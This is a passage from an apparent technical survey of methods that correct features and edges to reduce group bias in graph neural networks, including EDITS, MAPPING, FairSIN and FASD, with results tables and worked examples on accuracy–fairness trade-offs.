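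On Pokec-n, the swap kept the average number of neighbours at 16.5 and raised the average number from the other region from 0.7 to 8.1. By Wo and colleagues' count, 46,134 of the 66,569 users had no neighbour from the other region before the swap, and 8,183 had none after it.

The swap lowers homophily from about 96% to 51%, but it may affect structural bias much less. The method replaces old neighbours with similar ones, and the closer the resemblance, the less message passing changes. With perfect matches, message passing would not change at all, as in the six-person graph, where the distance stays at 1.33. This kind of swap mainly removes the information that group labels, or features closely tied to them, carry along the edges.

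On Pokec-n with a GCN, the full Fair-ICD method reduced ΔSP from 3.8 points to 0.7, while accuracy rose from 68.6% to 69.1%. However, Fair-ICD also trains an adversary to remove group information from the GNN's representations, and a small network to imitate the new neighbourhoods. The swapped graph itself could count as pre-processing, but Wo and colleagues did not test it without these additions.

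They argue that deletion discards information useful for the task, and in their comparison edge-dropping lowered accuracy to 67.2%. But the edge-dropping figures are identical to their results for NIFTY, which also perturbs features and flips sensitive attributes, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of deletion alone.

### Invented links and missing links

The objection to adding edges is that they represent relationships that never existed. *On Dyadic Fairness* warns that "adding fictitious links might mislead the directions of message passing" and damage the representations a model learns. Loveland and colleagues quote this warning and reply that adding edges can improve various tasks without harming accuracy. But the only work they cite for this is about adversarial attacks on GNNs, in which someone alters a graph to mislead the model.

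An invented edge can also harm a particular person. In a bank's network of payments, an edge to a known fraudster makes a client look suspicious. If the bank added edges between ethnic groups to reduce homophily, some honest clients would be linked to fraudsters they had never paid. Deleting an edge can harm a client too, for instance by removing a link to a reliable guarantor, but it does not cause anyone to be judged by a relationship they never had.

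Deleting edges cannot supply links that exclusion prevented from forming. Wo and colleagues found that 69% of Pokec-n users have no neighbour from the other region, so deletion can only leave these users with fewer neighbours from their own region. In the bound that Kose and colleagues use, the term α₁ depends on how many people have an edge to the other group. Deleting same-group edges never changes α₁, but adding edges between groups in Pokec-z would lower it.

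Much of the disagreement comes from treating the graph as both a record of who knows whom and an input that determines whose values a model mixes. Every invented edge makes the record less accurate, but in a model's input, an edge to a similar stranger may serve a person better than no edge. A data holder who publishes a graph can't control which way others will interpret it. Publishing the original edges with a separate list of suggested additions and weights would let users choose, but it would also give the uncorrected data to anyone who wanted it. Another option, used by a method called FairSIN, is to add information about the other group to people's features instead of adding edges.

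Some networks could also gain real edges. *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* (2025) examines whether new links can guide existing networks of users towards unbiased structures. A social network that suggests contacts could recommend people from other groups and record an edge only when both users accept. This would avoid fictitious links, but it would take time and depend on users wanting the contacts. A bank or statistics office with a finished dataset cannot add edges this way.

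Whichever edits a data holder makes, they can miss new problems if they check the result only by comparing same-group pairs with mixed pairs. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2026) shows that this comparison can hide differences between subgroups. Suppose a network has equal numbers of men and women, and a model recommends 60% of possible links between men, 20% of those between women and 40% of mixed ones. The same-group average is also 40%, so the parity gap is zero, even though men receive far more recommendations than women.

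## Correcting features and edges together

Message passing carries features along edges, so correcting the features changes the effect of the edges, and vice versa. If a data holder masks the savings column, links among rich men can no longer spread differences in savings. The savings column may also add less bias if the data holder instead changes the edges to mix the groups. Correcting features and edges separately can remove more information than necessary, or miss a difference that appears only after message passing.

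EDITS (2022) and MAPPING (2024) each correct both features and edges. Their experiments support opposite conclusions about whether features or edges contribute more bias.

### How EDITS changes the data

EDITS needs the features, the edges and everyone's sensitive group, but no labels. For each feature, it computes a list for each person: the recorded value, the value after one step of propagation, and so on up to H steps. It then adjusts the features and edges to make the distributions of these lists more similar in the two groups.

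Comparing whole lists is stricter than comparing values before and after propagation separately. Suppose two men have values of 0 and 8 that become 2 and 6 after one step, while two women have values of 0 and 8 that become 6 and 2. The two groups have the same values at each stage. But the man who started at 0 ends at 2 and the woman who started at 0 ends at 6, so a model that uses both numbers can tell the men from the women. EDITS still handles each feature separately, though, as b_attr does.

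To estimate the distance between the groups, EDITS relies on a second definition of the Wasserstein-1 distance:

W = the largest possible value of (mean of f in group 0) − (mean of f in group 1)

Here f can be any function whose output never changes by more than its input does. In the earlier example of three men with savings of 0, 4 and 8 and three women with 4 each, the best f is the distance from 4. It averages 2.67 for the men and 0 for the women, which gives the same W as sorting and pairing the values.

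Dong and colleagues train a one-layer neural network for each feature to act as f, and limit the size of its weights so that its output can't change too fast. The result is proportional to W, which is enough for reducing W. If the layer is purely linear, though, it can't represent a V-shaped function such as the distance from 4, so it would detect only differences in averages.

EDITS alternates between improving this estimate and changing the data to reduce it. It multiplies each feature by a weight θ between 0 and 1, and chooses the weights to minimize

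D + μ₁ × (total squared change in X) + μ₂ × (sum of the weights θ)

where D is the estimated distance, added up over all features. It also treats every entry of the adjacency matrix as a number between 0 and 1, and minimizes

D + μ₃ × (total squared change in A) + μ₄ × (sum of the entries of A)

The terms with μ₁ and μ₃ penalize departures from the original data. The terms with μ₂ and μ₄ push feature weights and edge weights towards zero.

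After the last round, EDITS masks a chosen number of features, starting with the lowest-weighted. Masking matters because a GNN can undo any shrinking that doesn't remove a feature entirely.

EDITS also turns the fractional edge weights back into edges. It deletes an edge if its weight fell by more than r times the largest fall, and connects two unconnected people if the weight between them rose by more than r times the largest rise. Suppose r is 0.5, the largest fall is 0.6 and the largest rise is 0.02. EDITS then deletes every edge whose weight fell by more than 0.3 and connects every unconnected pair whose weight rose by more than 0.01. All other pairs return to their original state. The published graph therefore differs from the weighted one that EDITS optimized, and may have more bias.

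This approach is hard to apply to large networks because the matrix has an entry for every pair of people, or 900 million entries for Credit and about 4.6 billion for the full Pokec-z. Dong and colleagues used much smaller versions of the Pokec networks, with 7,659 users in Pokec-z and 6,185 in Pokec-n, after dropping users with incomplete profiles.

*FairProp* (2026) raises a different objection to EDITS and FairEdit. Edges carry both useful information and information about the sensitive group, so changing them to remove the group information also disturbs the useful information, and neither method gives explicit control over this trade-off. The μ₃ penalty in EDITS limits how much the edges change, but it doesn't distinguish valuable edges from useless ones.

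### The 2022 results

Dong and colleagues tested EDITS on six networks with three GNNs: GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN. Five were German, Credit, Recidivism and the two small Pokec samples. The sixth, UCSD34, links 4,132 Facebook users at the University of California San Diego. Its sensitive attribute is gender, and the task is to predict whether a student has a particular major. The table gives the results for GCN, with ΔSP in percentage points.

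| Dataset | Fall in feature bias | Fall in structural bias | ΔSP before | ΔSP after | Fall in ΔSP | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 77% | 47% | 12.93 | 9.13 | 29% | 73.62% | 70.16% |
| German | 62% | 66% | 43.14 | 2.04 | 95% | 74.46% | 71.01% |
| Recidivism | 59% | 53% | 7.89 | 5.39 | 32% | 86.91% | 85.96% |
| Pokec-z | 23% | 10% | 5.70 | 2.74 | 52% | 67.83% | 67.38% |
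| Pokec-n | 22% | 14% | 3.36 | 0.91 | 73% | 63.24% | 61.82% |
| UCSD34 | 9% | 7% | 1.27 | 0.27 | 79% | 63.33% | 62.43% |

Both ΔSP and ΔEO fell in all 18 combinations of network and GNN, so the fairness gains were not limited to one type of GNN. AUC fell in 13 of the combinations, by at most 3.5 points.

The size of the gain on German needs some caution because the reported figures can't show whether the model judged men and women more evenly or simply approved nearly everyone. About 70% of the clients are good credit risks, so approving everyone would give an F1 of about 82.4% and a ΔSP of zero. The GCN trained on the corrected graph also had an F1 of 82.4%. Its AUC of 71% shows that it still ranked clients better than chance, but ΔSP depends on how many clients from each group are above the cut-off. UCSD34 has a similar problem. An F1 of about 94% with an AUC of only 63% suggests that the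 model gave almost everyone the same prediction, which left little room for a gap.

The table also shows that measured bias in the data is a poor guide to the effect on predictions. Credit had the largest percentage fall in feature bias and the smallest in ΔSP, while UCSD34 had the smallest fall in feature bias and the second largest in ΔSP. Among the datasets other than German, the more feature bias fell, the less ΔSP fell.

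Percentages exaggerate this mismatch because some gaps were already small. The 79% fall on UCSD34 is only one percentage point. In absolute terms, feature bias and ΔSP both fell most on German and second most on Credit. But feature bias fell only about twice as far on German as on Credit, while ΔSP fell nearly 11 times as far. One likely reason for such mismatches is that shrinking a column lowers its measured bias, but a GNN can still use the column.

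A test of the settings on German shows the same weakness. When Dong and colleagues reduced μ₁ from 0.1 to 0.00001, feature bias hardly changed, from 2.38 to 2.34 thousandths, but ΔSP fell from 4.6 points to 2.9 and F1 fell from 80.0% to 76.2%. A data holder who chose the settings by feature bias alone would miss these changes in ΔSP and F1.

EDITS can also handle more than two groups by reducing the sum of squared distances between every pair of groups. On a synthetic network with three groups, it cut feature bias by 49% to 61%, depending on the pair, while AUC stayed at about 67%.

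### How MAPPING works

Song and Palanisamy correct the features first and then the edges. MAPPING measures bias with distance covariance, the quantity in the numerator of the distance correlation formula. The method has four steps:

1. **Masking.** Calculate each feature's distance correlation with the sensitive attribute and with the label. Remove features that are among the most closely related to the sensitive attribute and also among the least related to the label. Also remove any feature whose correlation with the sensitive attribute exceeds a set threshold, such as 70%, however useful it is.
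2. **Reconstruction.** Learn a weight for each remaining feature.
3. **Edge weighting.** Train a GNN to predict the task labels while learning a weight for each existing edge. Penalize distance covariance between the predictions and the sensitive attribute.
4. **Pruning.** Delete edges whose weights are below a threshold, which was 0.65 on German, and restore the others to full strength.

The reconstruction step minimizes

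(change in the features) + λ₁ × (sum of the weights) + λ₂ × dCov²(features, S) − λ₃ × (adversary's error)

The adversary works from the reweighted features, and its error has a minus sign because MAPPING tries to make it large.

Song and Palanisamy describe distance covariance as unaffected by scale, but only distance correlation is. Multiplying all the features by 0.01 would reduce the λ₂ penalty by 99% without removing any information. The masking step doesn't have this weakness because it deletes whole columns.

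MAPPING uses the task labels in both masking and edge weighting, so its correction depends on the task, although its output can be used with any type of GNN. The correction in EDITS does not depend on the task, but the method cannot identify which features and edges are worth keeping.

The settings also vary widely between datasets. The weight on the fairness penalty for edges, λ₄, was 515 on Recidivism and 134,000 on Credit, so a data holder can't copy values used elsewhere. Calculating distance covariance for several features at once takes time proportional to the square of the number of people, and Song and Palanisamy leave very large graphs to future work.

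### MAPPING's results

Song and Palanisamy tested MAPPING on German, Recidivism and Credit. The table gives averages over ten runs, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points. In each pair, the first figure is for the original graph and the second for the corrected one.

| Dataset | GNN | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | 72.0 → 70.8 | 31.4 → 4.5 | 22.6 → 4.0 |
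| German | GraphSAGE | 71.8 → 70.8 | 14.0 → 3.7 | 7.1 → 2.4 |
| German | GIN | 71.9 → 73.4 | 14.1 → 2.2 | 9.8 → 2.4 |
| Recidivism | GCN | 87.5 → 88.9 | 9.3 → 2.8 | 8.2 → 0.7 |
| Recidivism | GraphSAGE | 85.9 → 87.3 | 4.4 → 3.5 | 3.3 → 3.3 |
| Recidivism | GIN | 87.6 → 82.7 | 9.9 → 2.5 | 7.8 → 1.6 |
| Credit | GCN | 76.2 → 76.7 | 9.0 → 1.4 | 6.1 → 0.2 |
| Credit | GraphSAGE | 78.7 → 80.2 | 19.5 → 4.9 | 15.9 → 2.6 |
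| Credit | GIN | 74.8 → 78.3 | 9.4 → 5.1 | 7.4 → 3.9 |

ΔSP fell in all nine cases, and accuracy rose in six. Song and Palanisamy attribute the accuracy gains to the removal of unhelpful features and noisy edges. That is plausible, but this advantage comes from knowing the task. The accuracy losses also varied in size. With GIN on Recidivism, accuracy fell by nearly five points.

They also corrected German for gender and age together, using the same settings as for gender alone. With GCN, ΔSP fell from 36.2 to 9.3 points for gender and from 28.6 to 4.9 for age, while accuracy rose from 65.7% to 69.5%. With GraphSAGE, ΔSP fell from 19.5 to 11.7 points for gender and from 15.9 to 7.1 for age, but average accuracy fell from 71.6% to 67.4% and varied widely between runs. GIN had small average gaps even on the original graph, at 3.0 points for gender and 2.2 for age. Its accuracy of 70.0% suggests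 it approved nearly everyone.

Small gaps for gender and for age don't rule out a large gap for a combination of the two. Suppose equal numbers of young women, older women, young men and older men apply to a bank. If the bank approves 70% of young women and older men but only 30% of older women and young men, the approval rate is 50% for each gender and each age group. Distance covariance can detect this pattern because it treats gender and age as a pair, but the reported gaps would both be zero.

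### Whether features or edges matter more

Dong and colleagues tested the feature correction and the edge correction in EDITS separately on German, Credit and two synthetic networks. On all four networks, correcting only the edges made a GCN's predictions fairer than correcting only the features did. Song and Palanisamy found the opposite when they tested the two corrections in MAPPING separately on German (see the ΔSP figures below).

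| GNN | Original graph | Only edges corrected | Only features corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 31.4 | 25.7 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 14.0 | 16.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| GIN | 14.1 | 18.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Correcting only the edges increased ΔSP with two of the three GNNs. Since both papers use the German dataset, differences between datasets can't fully explain the disagreement.

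A better explanation is that each experiment compares a correction with a much weaker one. EDITS mostly shrinks features, which a GNN can reverse, but it can add and delete edges. MAPPING removes whole feature columns, but it never adds edges, and Song and Palanisamy say it prunes only a small portion of German's edges.

One of the synthetic networks in the EDITS test supports this explanation. Its edges don't depend on gender, so all of the original bias is in the features. Correcting the edges still reduced ΔSP more than correcting the features did, which means that a larger reduction from edge correction doesn't show that the bias came from the edges.

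Song and Palanisamy also concluded from their four synthetic datasets that most of the bias comes from the features, but the way they generated the data made this result likely. In one of the biased feature columns, the two groups' means were −10 and 10 with a standard deviation of 1, so a single cut-off would separate the groups almost perfectly.

The experiment compared an extreme bias in the features with a moderate one in the edges. Given the group sizes, edges that ignored group membership would give a sensitive homophily of 68% for one attribute and 60% for the other, while the biased edges gave about 80% and 67%.

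In the German dataset, the question is hard to define because the edges come from the features. Agarwal and colleagues linked two clients if their similarity was at least 80% of the maximum, and used cut-offs of 60% for Recidivism and 70% for Credit. An error in the recorded features can therefore affect predictions both directly and through the edges.

*Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023) gives this as the reason a plain neural network can combine accuracy and fairness well on Recidivism and Credit. Qian and colleagues found a much larger ΔSP for a GCN than for a plain network on German, Recidivism (7.4 points against 0.8) and Credit (11.5 against 2.3). Although these results seem to suggest that the edges cause most of the bias, the GCN also needs features that differ between groups, or that come to differ after propagation, and a correction can remove those features too.

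Bias can't always be split into a share from features and a share from edges. In the six-person graph, masking the only feature would remove all of the structural bias, and so would deleting every edge, so adding the two effects would count the same bias twice.

The settings test on German hints at a similar interaction. With a GCN, ΔSP was 35.3 points when a high penalty kept EDITS from changing the features, and 34.2 when a high penalty kept it from changing the edges. With low penalties on both, ΔSP was 4.0, so neither correction did much without the other. This evidence comes from only one dataset, and one result is puzzling. With the edges held nearly fixed, structural bias stayed close to its original level, although correcting the features should have lowered it.

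The balance between structural bias and feature bias can also differ between networks. Lee, Shin and Kim (2024), in *Disentangling, Amplifying, and Debiasing*, applied the EDITS measures to five datasets. Structural bias was 1.2 times feature bias on Recidivism, 1.8 times on Credit, and 20 times on the full Pokec-z, where feature bias was close to zero. They also argue that features and edges can interact to produce a bias that isn't evident in either alone, which they call potential bias.

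Graphs of real friendships are a cleaner test because nobody constructed their edges from the features. On Pokec-n, Qian and colleagues found a ΔSP of 6.6 points for the plain neural network and 7.8 for the GCN, so most of the gap was present without any edges. A data holder with a known task can make the same comparison before deciding what to correct. If the plain network has a large gap, correcting the edges alone is unlikely to be enough. If the gap appears only in the GNN, correcting either the features or the edges might remove it, and the better choice is the one that loses less useful information.

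### Joint methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods often combine changes to features and edges with changes to the model. Yang and colleagues adjust both the features and the messages between neighbours, but they do so while adapting an already trained GNN. Wo and colleagues combine their neighbour swap with extra features designed to be unbiased, but they also keep the original features. Any group information in the original features therefore remains, and the method relies partly on an adversary during training to suppress it.

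Alchihabi and Guo (2025), in *Unbiased GNN Learning via Fairness-Aware Subgraph Diffusion*, propose a method closer to pre-processing, called FASD. It learns to recognize bias by first adding more of it:

1. Sample many small subgraphs, each starting from one person and spreading to some of their neighbours, then to some of those people's neighbours.
2. Train a GNN to predict each person's sensitive group from these subgraphs.
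3. Change the features and edges in the direction that makes this prediction easier, and add random noise.
4. Train two more networks to estimate these changes, one for features and one for edges.
5. Use those networks on the original subgraphs to remove whatever resembles the added bias, and then drop the weakest edges.

An ordinary GNN then trains on the corrected subgraphs. Compared with training on uncorrected subgraphs, FASD reduced ΔSP from 3.3 to 0.9 points on the basketball network, from 3.9 to 2.3 on Pokec-z and from 2.7 to 0.8 on Pokec-n. Accuracy rose by more than a point on the basketball network and Pokec-n, but fell from 67.7% to 66.2% on Pokec-z. Adding only random noise in the third step was less effective on all three networks, with ΔSP at 3.1, 4.8 and 1.7, which suggests the deliberately added bias contributes to the result.

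FASD doesn't use task labels to correct the data, so a data holder could publish its output before anyone has chosen a task. But the output is a set of overlapping subgraphs. The same person can have different corrected features in different subgraphs, so users have to average the predictions for each person. The best strength for the added bias also varied, from 0.1 on the basketball network to 10 on the Pokec networks. Alchihabi and Guo judged strengths by accuracy and ΔSP, which a data holder can't measure without a task.

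Another approach, graph condensation, replaces the network with a much smaller synthetic one, usually to reduce the compute needed for training. According to *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning*, GNNs trained on condensed graphs tend to be more biased than those trained on the full graph, partly because synthetic nodes usually have no sensitive group for a fairness method to use. Two earlier methods, GCARe and FGD, build fairness goals into the condensation.

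*FairGC* gives every synthetic node a sensitive group. On Pokec-n, it replaces 66,569 users with about 3,300 synthetic ones, and on Credit it replaces 30,000 clients with 300. It keeps the shares of each label and each sensitive group the same as in the original data, but these shares don't determine how many members of each group have each label. If 50 of 100 synthetic clients are women and 60 of the 100 repay, anywhere from 10 to 50 of the women could repay.

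The synthetic features start as copies of real people's features, and FairGC adjusts them until a small neural network can use them to predict the synthetic labels. The formula for this step doesn't penalize differences between groups. FairGC then links synthetic nodes that have similar features. It doesn't use the original edges, so the condensed version of a friendship network no longer records who is friends with whom. Finally, a specially designed model trains on the features and a mathematical summary of the new network's overall shape.

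With region as the sensitive attribute, this combination had a ΔSP of 0.6 points on Pokec-n and 0.1 on Pokec-z, compared with 3.8 and 3.4 for GCond, a standard condensation method from 2022. Its accuracy was one to two points higher than GCond's on both datasets. On Credit, GCond's ΔSP was already low at 0.6 points, and FairGC's was 0.2.

Most of this improvement seems to come from the special model. Replacing FairGC's condensation step with a conventional one raised ΔSP only to 0.7 on Pokec-n and 1.9 on Pokec-z, while removing the special model raised it to 3.8 and 3.4. But the figures without the special model are almost all identical to those for GCond, so that version appears to leave out FairGC's condensation step too. If so, the experiments don't measure how an ordinary GNN performs on FairGC's condensed graph, which a data holder would need to know before publishing it.

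## What information a correction removes

Suppose a bank masks the occupation column in its client network because occupation is a strong proxy for gender. This removes evidence of clients' gender, as intended. It also removes whatever occupation revealed about who will repay a loan, the label the bank's model predicts. And it removes what other people could have learned from the column, such as where the professional communities are or which clients are likely to know each other.

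Experiments on graph corrections mostly measure the loss of information about the label. The main tests of EDITS and MAPPING, for example, measure how well a model predicts one label per dataset.

### What one AUC figure can miss

AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, can fall after a correction even if the model ranks people within each group as well as before. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women repay their loans. A model that uses only gender, and scores every man above every woman, has an AUC of 65%. Hiding gender from the model lowers its AUC to 50%, although it gave everyone of the same gender the same score even before the correction. Calculating AUC separately for men and women avoids this problem, because each AUC falls only if the correction removes information that distinguishes people of the same gender.

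AUC can also rise after a correction. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that with EDITS, a GNN's AUC fell from 67.4% to 60.0% on German but rose from 84.6% to 92.3% on Recidivism. EDITS doesn't use the labels, so it can't have added information about who got bail. The corrected graph was probably easier for the GNN to use. AUC measures what one type of model extracts from the data, and another model might extract more from either version.

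### A loss that no method can avoid

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if predictions satisfy statistical parity and the groups have different label rates. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how large it must be. Let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of each group with a positive label, and e₀ and e₁ the model's error rates in each group. Then

e₀ + e₁ ≥ | r₀ − r₁ |

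The proof is short. If a model gives positive predictions to a share q of a group whose label rate is r, it must be wrong about at least | q − r | of the group. For example, if 60 of 100 men have positive labels and the model predicts only 45 positives, at least 15 men get a wrong prediction. Under statistical parity, q is the same for both groups, so

e₀ + e₁ ≥ | r₀ − q | + | r₁ − q |

The distances from q to r₀ and from q to r₁ add up to at least the distance between r₀ and r₁, which gives the result.

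With label rates of 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.3, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more. The choice of q determines how the errors are divided between the groups. The last column assumes that men make up 90% of the population.

| Share of each group predicted positive | Lowest possible error, men | Lowest possible error, women | Lowest possible error, everyone |
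|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.27 |

A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would choose the first row, where the model misclassifies 30% of the women. Kamiran and Calders' rule predicts the overall loss of 3 points, but it doesn't show that this loss can fall entirely on the smaller group.

The bound applies to pre-processing because if a corrected graph contained no information about group membership, every model trained on it would satisfy statistical parity. A weaker bound applies to partial corrections, where the errors sum to at least the difference in label rates minus ΔSP. In the example, allowing a ΔSP of 0.1 lowers the minimum sum from 0.3 to 0.2.

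Real methods often lose more than the bound requires. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network to predict high income from US census data in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women are labeled high-income. They then added an adversary of increasing strength to remove gender from the network's representations.

| Training | Sum of the two error rates | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
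| strength 1 | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| strength 5 | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| strength 50 | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

Most of the gap disappeared with a 2-point increase in error. Increasing the strength from 5 to 50 then added another 6.5 points of error and reduced ΔSP by only 0.4. At that stage the adversary was mostly destroying information about income.

The usual graph datasets are a weak test of how much accuracy a correction loses, because their label rates differ little between groups. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) gives the number of people with each label in each group. From these counts, the label rates differ by 7.5 percentage points on Recidivism, 5.6 on Credit, 6.6 on Pokec-z and 1.5 on Pokec-n. A method can reach parity on these datasets with little loss of accuracy and still lose a lot on datasets where the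 rates differ more.

Sasaki also built a network of 1.1 million people from Wikidata, an open database. The task is to predict whether someone is a politician. Among people with known labels, 77% of the men are politicians but only 21% of the women. Under statistical parity, the error rates for men and women would have to sum to at least 56 percentage points, so the model would be wrong about at least 28% of one group.

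### If the labels are wrong

The bound counts every disagreement with the recorded labels as an error. Suppose 60% of men and 60% of women would repay their loans, but the bank's records wrongly list half of the reliable women as bad risks, so the recorded rates are 60% for men and 30% for women. A model that identified every reliable client would satisfy statistical parity but disagree with the records for 30% of the women. If the records were accurate, a model that made the same predictions would approve loans for women who can't repay them. The measured error for women is 30% in both cases.

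*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers training data that are accurate for one group but misrepresent the other, for instance because members are missing at a rate that depends on their true labels. A fairness constraint can then make a classifier more accurate for the real population. *ABCFair* (2024) found this pattern in a dataset on school performance that has both a biased and an unbiased label for each person. All the models were trained on the biased labels. The fairer ones were less accurate on those labels but more accurate on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a ranking based on recorded labels can favour the wrong methods.

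Few datasets have a second set of labels, so researchers would usually need to collect one. How to do this depends on what the label records. In Recidivism, the label is a decision about bail, which a judge's prejudice can affect directly. Other experts could reassess a sample of cases without knowing the defendants' race. A bank that doesn't know whether rejected applicants would have repaid could approve a random few of them and see who does. If the corrected model disagrees with the old labels mostly in cases where the new labels also disagree with them, the lower accuracy isn't a real loss. If the new labels confirm the old ones in the cases where the model disagrees, the correction has removed useful information.

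### FairSIN: adding information instead of removing it

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FairSIN*, argue that masking features and dropping edges both discard useful information along with sensitive information. Their method instead adds information to offset the difference between groups. It averages the features of each person's neighbours in the other group, multiplies the average by a number δ, and adds the result to the person's own features.

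Suppose men have average savings of 8 and women 4, and everyone's neighbours in the other group are typical of that group.

| δ | Women's average after the addition | Men's average after the addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 |

The gap is proportional to 1 − δ, so it shrinks as δ increases, disappears at δ = 1 and reverses above that. If two women's male neighbours have the same average savings, both women get the same addition, so the differences between them remain. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple model that predicts the sensitive attribute from the features.

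Two versions of the method count as pre-processing, because they need neither task labels nor a particular GNN:

- **FairSIN-G** changes the edges. It gives every edge between groups a weight of 1 + δ and leaves the others at 1.
- **FairSIN-F** changes the features. Because most Pokec-n users have no neighbour from the other region, it trains a small neural network to predict the average features of a person's other-group neighbours from the person's own features. It then adds δ times this prediction to everyone's features.

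The full version of FairSIN repeats the addition in every GNN layer and trains the GNN against an adversary, so it is an in-processing method.

FairSIN-F adds less information than its description suggests. Once its network is trained, the corrected features depend only on a person's original features, so they contain nothing new about that person. Two people with identical features get the same addition even if they belong to different groups. The correction may not remove any information either. If different records always have different corrected features, someone who knew the formula could in principle recover the originals. The addition can still change what a GNN learns by making some patterns easier to use than others.

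The table gives results for a GCN, with accuracy in percent followed by ΔSP in percentage points.

| Dataset | Original graph | FairSIN-G | FairSIN-F | Full FairSIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 87.6 / 6.9 | 85.6 / 6.6 | 87.6 / 5.5 | 87.7 / 4.6 |
| Pokec-n | 68.6 / 3.8 | 68.2 / 2.6 | 68.0 / 1.2 | 69.3 / 0.6 |
| Pokec-z | 66.8 / 4.0 | 65.7 / 3.5 | 66.4 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 1.5 |

Yang and colleagues also tested GIN and GraphSAGE. FairSIN-F lowered ΔSP in all nine combinations of dataset and GNN, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 points. FairSIN-G was less reliable, and with GraphSAGE on Recidivism it raised ΔSP from 1.1 to 4.0 points. FairSIN-G can only strengthen existing edges, so it would change nothing in the six-person graph, where no edge joins the two groups.

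The evidence that filtering loses more information is strongest on Recidivism. There, a GCN's accuracy fell to 84.7% with FairVGNN, which masks features, and to 82.4% with NIFTY, which drops edges and perturbs features. On Pokec-n, FairVGNN reached 66.1%, NIFTY 67.2% and FairSIN-F 68.0%, but FairSIN-F's lead is small compared with the variation between runs. FairVGNN and NIFTY also differ from FairSIN-F in that both intervene during training. Because each dataset had only one task, the experiments don't show whether FairSIN preserves more information for other uses.

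Later comparisons of FairSIN are mixed. Sasaki tested the full version with a GCN on nine graphs and found that ΔSP rose on six of them, while accuracy also rose on six. On Wikidata, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 73.0%, but ΔSP rose from 2.0 to 21.1 points. The plain GCN's 2.0-point gap is misleading, because labelling everyone a politician would give almost the same accuracy. Sasaki also stopped training when accuracy was highest, whereas FairSIN's original code balances accuracy against fairness, so this test gave fairness less weight than the original code does.

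Pérez-Peralta and colleagues found almost no difference between FairSIN and a plain GCN on average across several datasets. FairSIN had an accuracy of 66.5% and a ΔSP of 8.5 points, compared with 66.4% and 8.6 for the GCN. *FairGE* (2026) reports better results for FairSIN, with ΔSP falling from 5.2 to 4.9 points, from 8.6 to 4.5 and from 7.1 to 4.3 in three comparisons with a GCN. None of these comparisons lists FairSIN-F separately, so the evidence for its good results still comes only from the original experiments.

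### The information bottleneck

Another approach specifies which information to keep and removes the rest. It relies on mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* presents a method called FairMIB, which looks for a representation Z that minimizes

I(S; Z) + Σ I(Gᵥ; Z | S, Y), while keeping I(Y; Z | S) ≥ r

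S is the sensitive attribute and Y is the label. The three Gᵥ are views of the graph: the features alone, the edges alone, and the features after propagation. The first term measures how much Z reveals about the group. The second penalizes any information Z retains from the graph beyond what the group and the label account for. The condition requires Z to keep at least an amount r of information about the label among people of the same group. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, gender helps predict repayment, but that doesn't count towards r because the formula treats gender as already known.

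These quantities are too hard to calculate exactly for a large graph, so FairMIB trains neural networks using approximate bounds on them. It trains a classifier at the same time and gives it each person's true sensitive attribute, so that Z does not have to contain that attribute. GRAFair, an earlier method described in *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck* (2024), uses a similar objective. Both methods act while a model is learning to predict a particular label, so neither is pre-processing.

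On Recidivism, FairMIB reduced ΔSP from 6.9 to 1.2 points compared with a plain GCN and raised AUC from 87.4% to 89.2%. On German, it reduced ΔSP from 33.8 to 0.4 points, but AUC fell from 73.5% to 65.6%, so the model ranked clients much less accurately. F1 on German rose from 80.8% to 82.5%, but this is weak evidence that the correction kept useful information, because approving every client gives about the same F1.

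A data holder could publish Z in place of the graph, but Z would be useful only for predicting the same label. The second term penalizes all other information, including communities, likely links and features that matter for other tasks, so the better the information bottleneck works, the less of this information Z keeps.

### Communities and likely links

Corrections that need no label can also damage a graph for other uses. Suppose a social network includes a women's football team and a mixed choir, each with 16 members and 40 friendships. Half of the choir's friendships are between a man and a woman. A correction that keeps every mixed-gender friendship and a quarter of the same-gender ones would leave the choir with 25 friendships and the team with 10. Connecting 16 people takes at least 15 friendships, so the team would split into separate groups. Someone looking for communities might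 then miss the team, while a model that predicts each user's field of work might be just as accurate as before.

Link prediction is the most common test of this kind of loss, and Laclau and colleagues used it to check their repair. *FairProp* compares several methods on citation networks. The table gives AUC in percent, followed by the parity gap in percentage points. The parity gap is the difference in average predicted probability between same-group and mixed pairs. The plain model is APPNP, a GNN that makes a prediction from each node's features and then spreads it along the edges. FairWire penalizes structural bias.

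| Method | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain model | 90.8 / 3.1 | 88.5 / 1.4 | 95.7 / 8.1 |
| EDITS | 90.5 / 0.9 | 87.9 / 0.8 | 96.6 / 2.8 |
| FairDrop | 92.2 / 2.2 | 90.0 / 1.5 | 96.7 / 6.0 |
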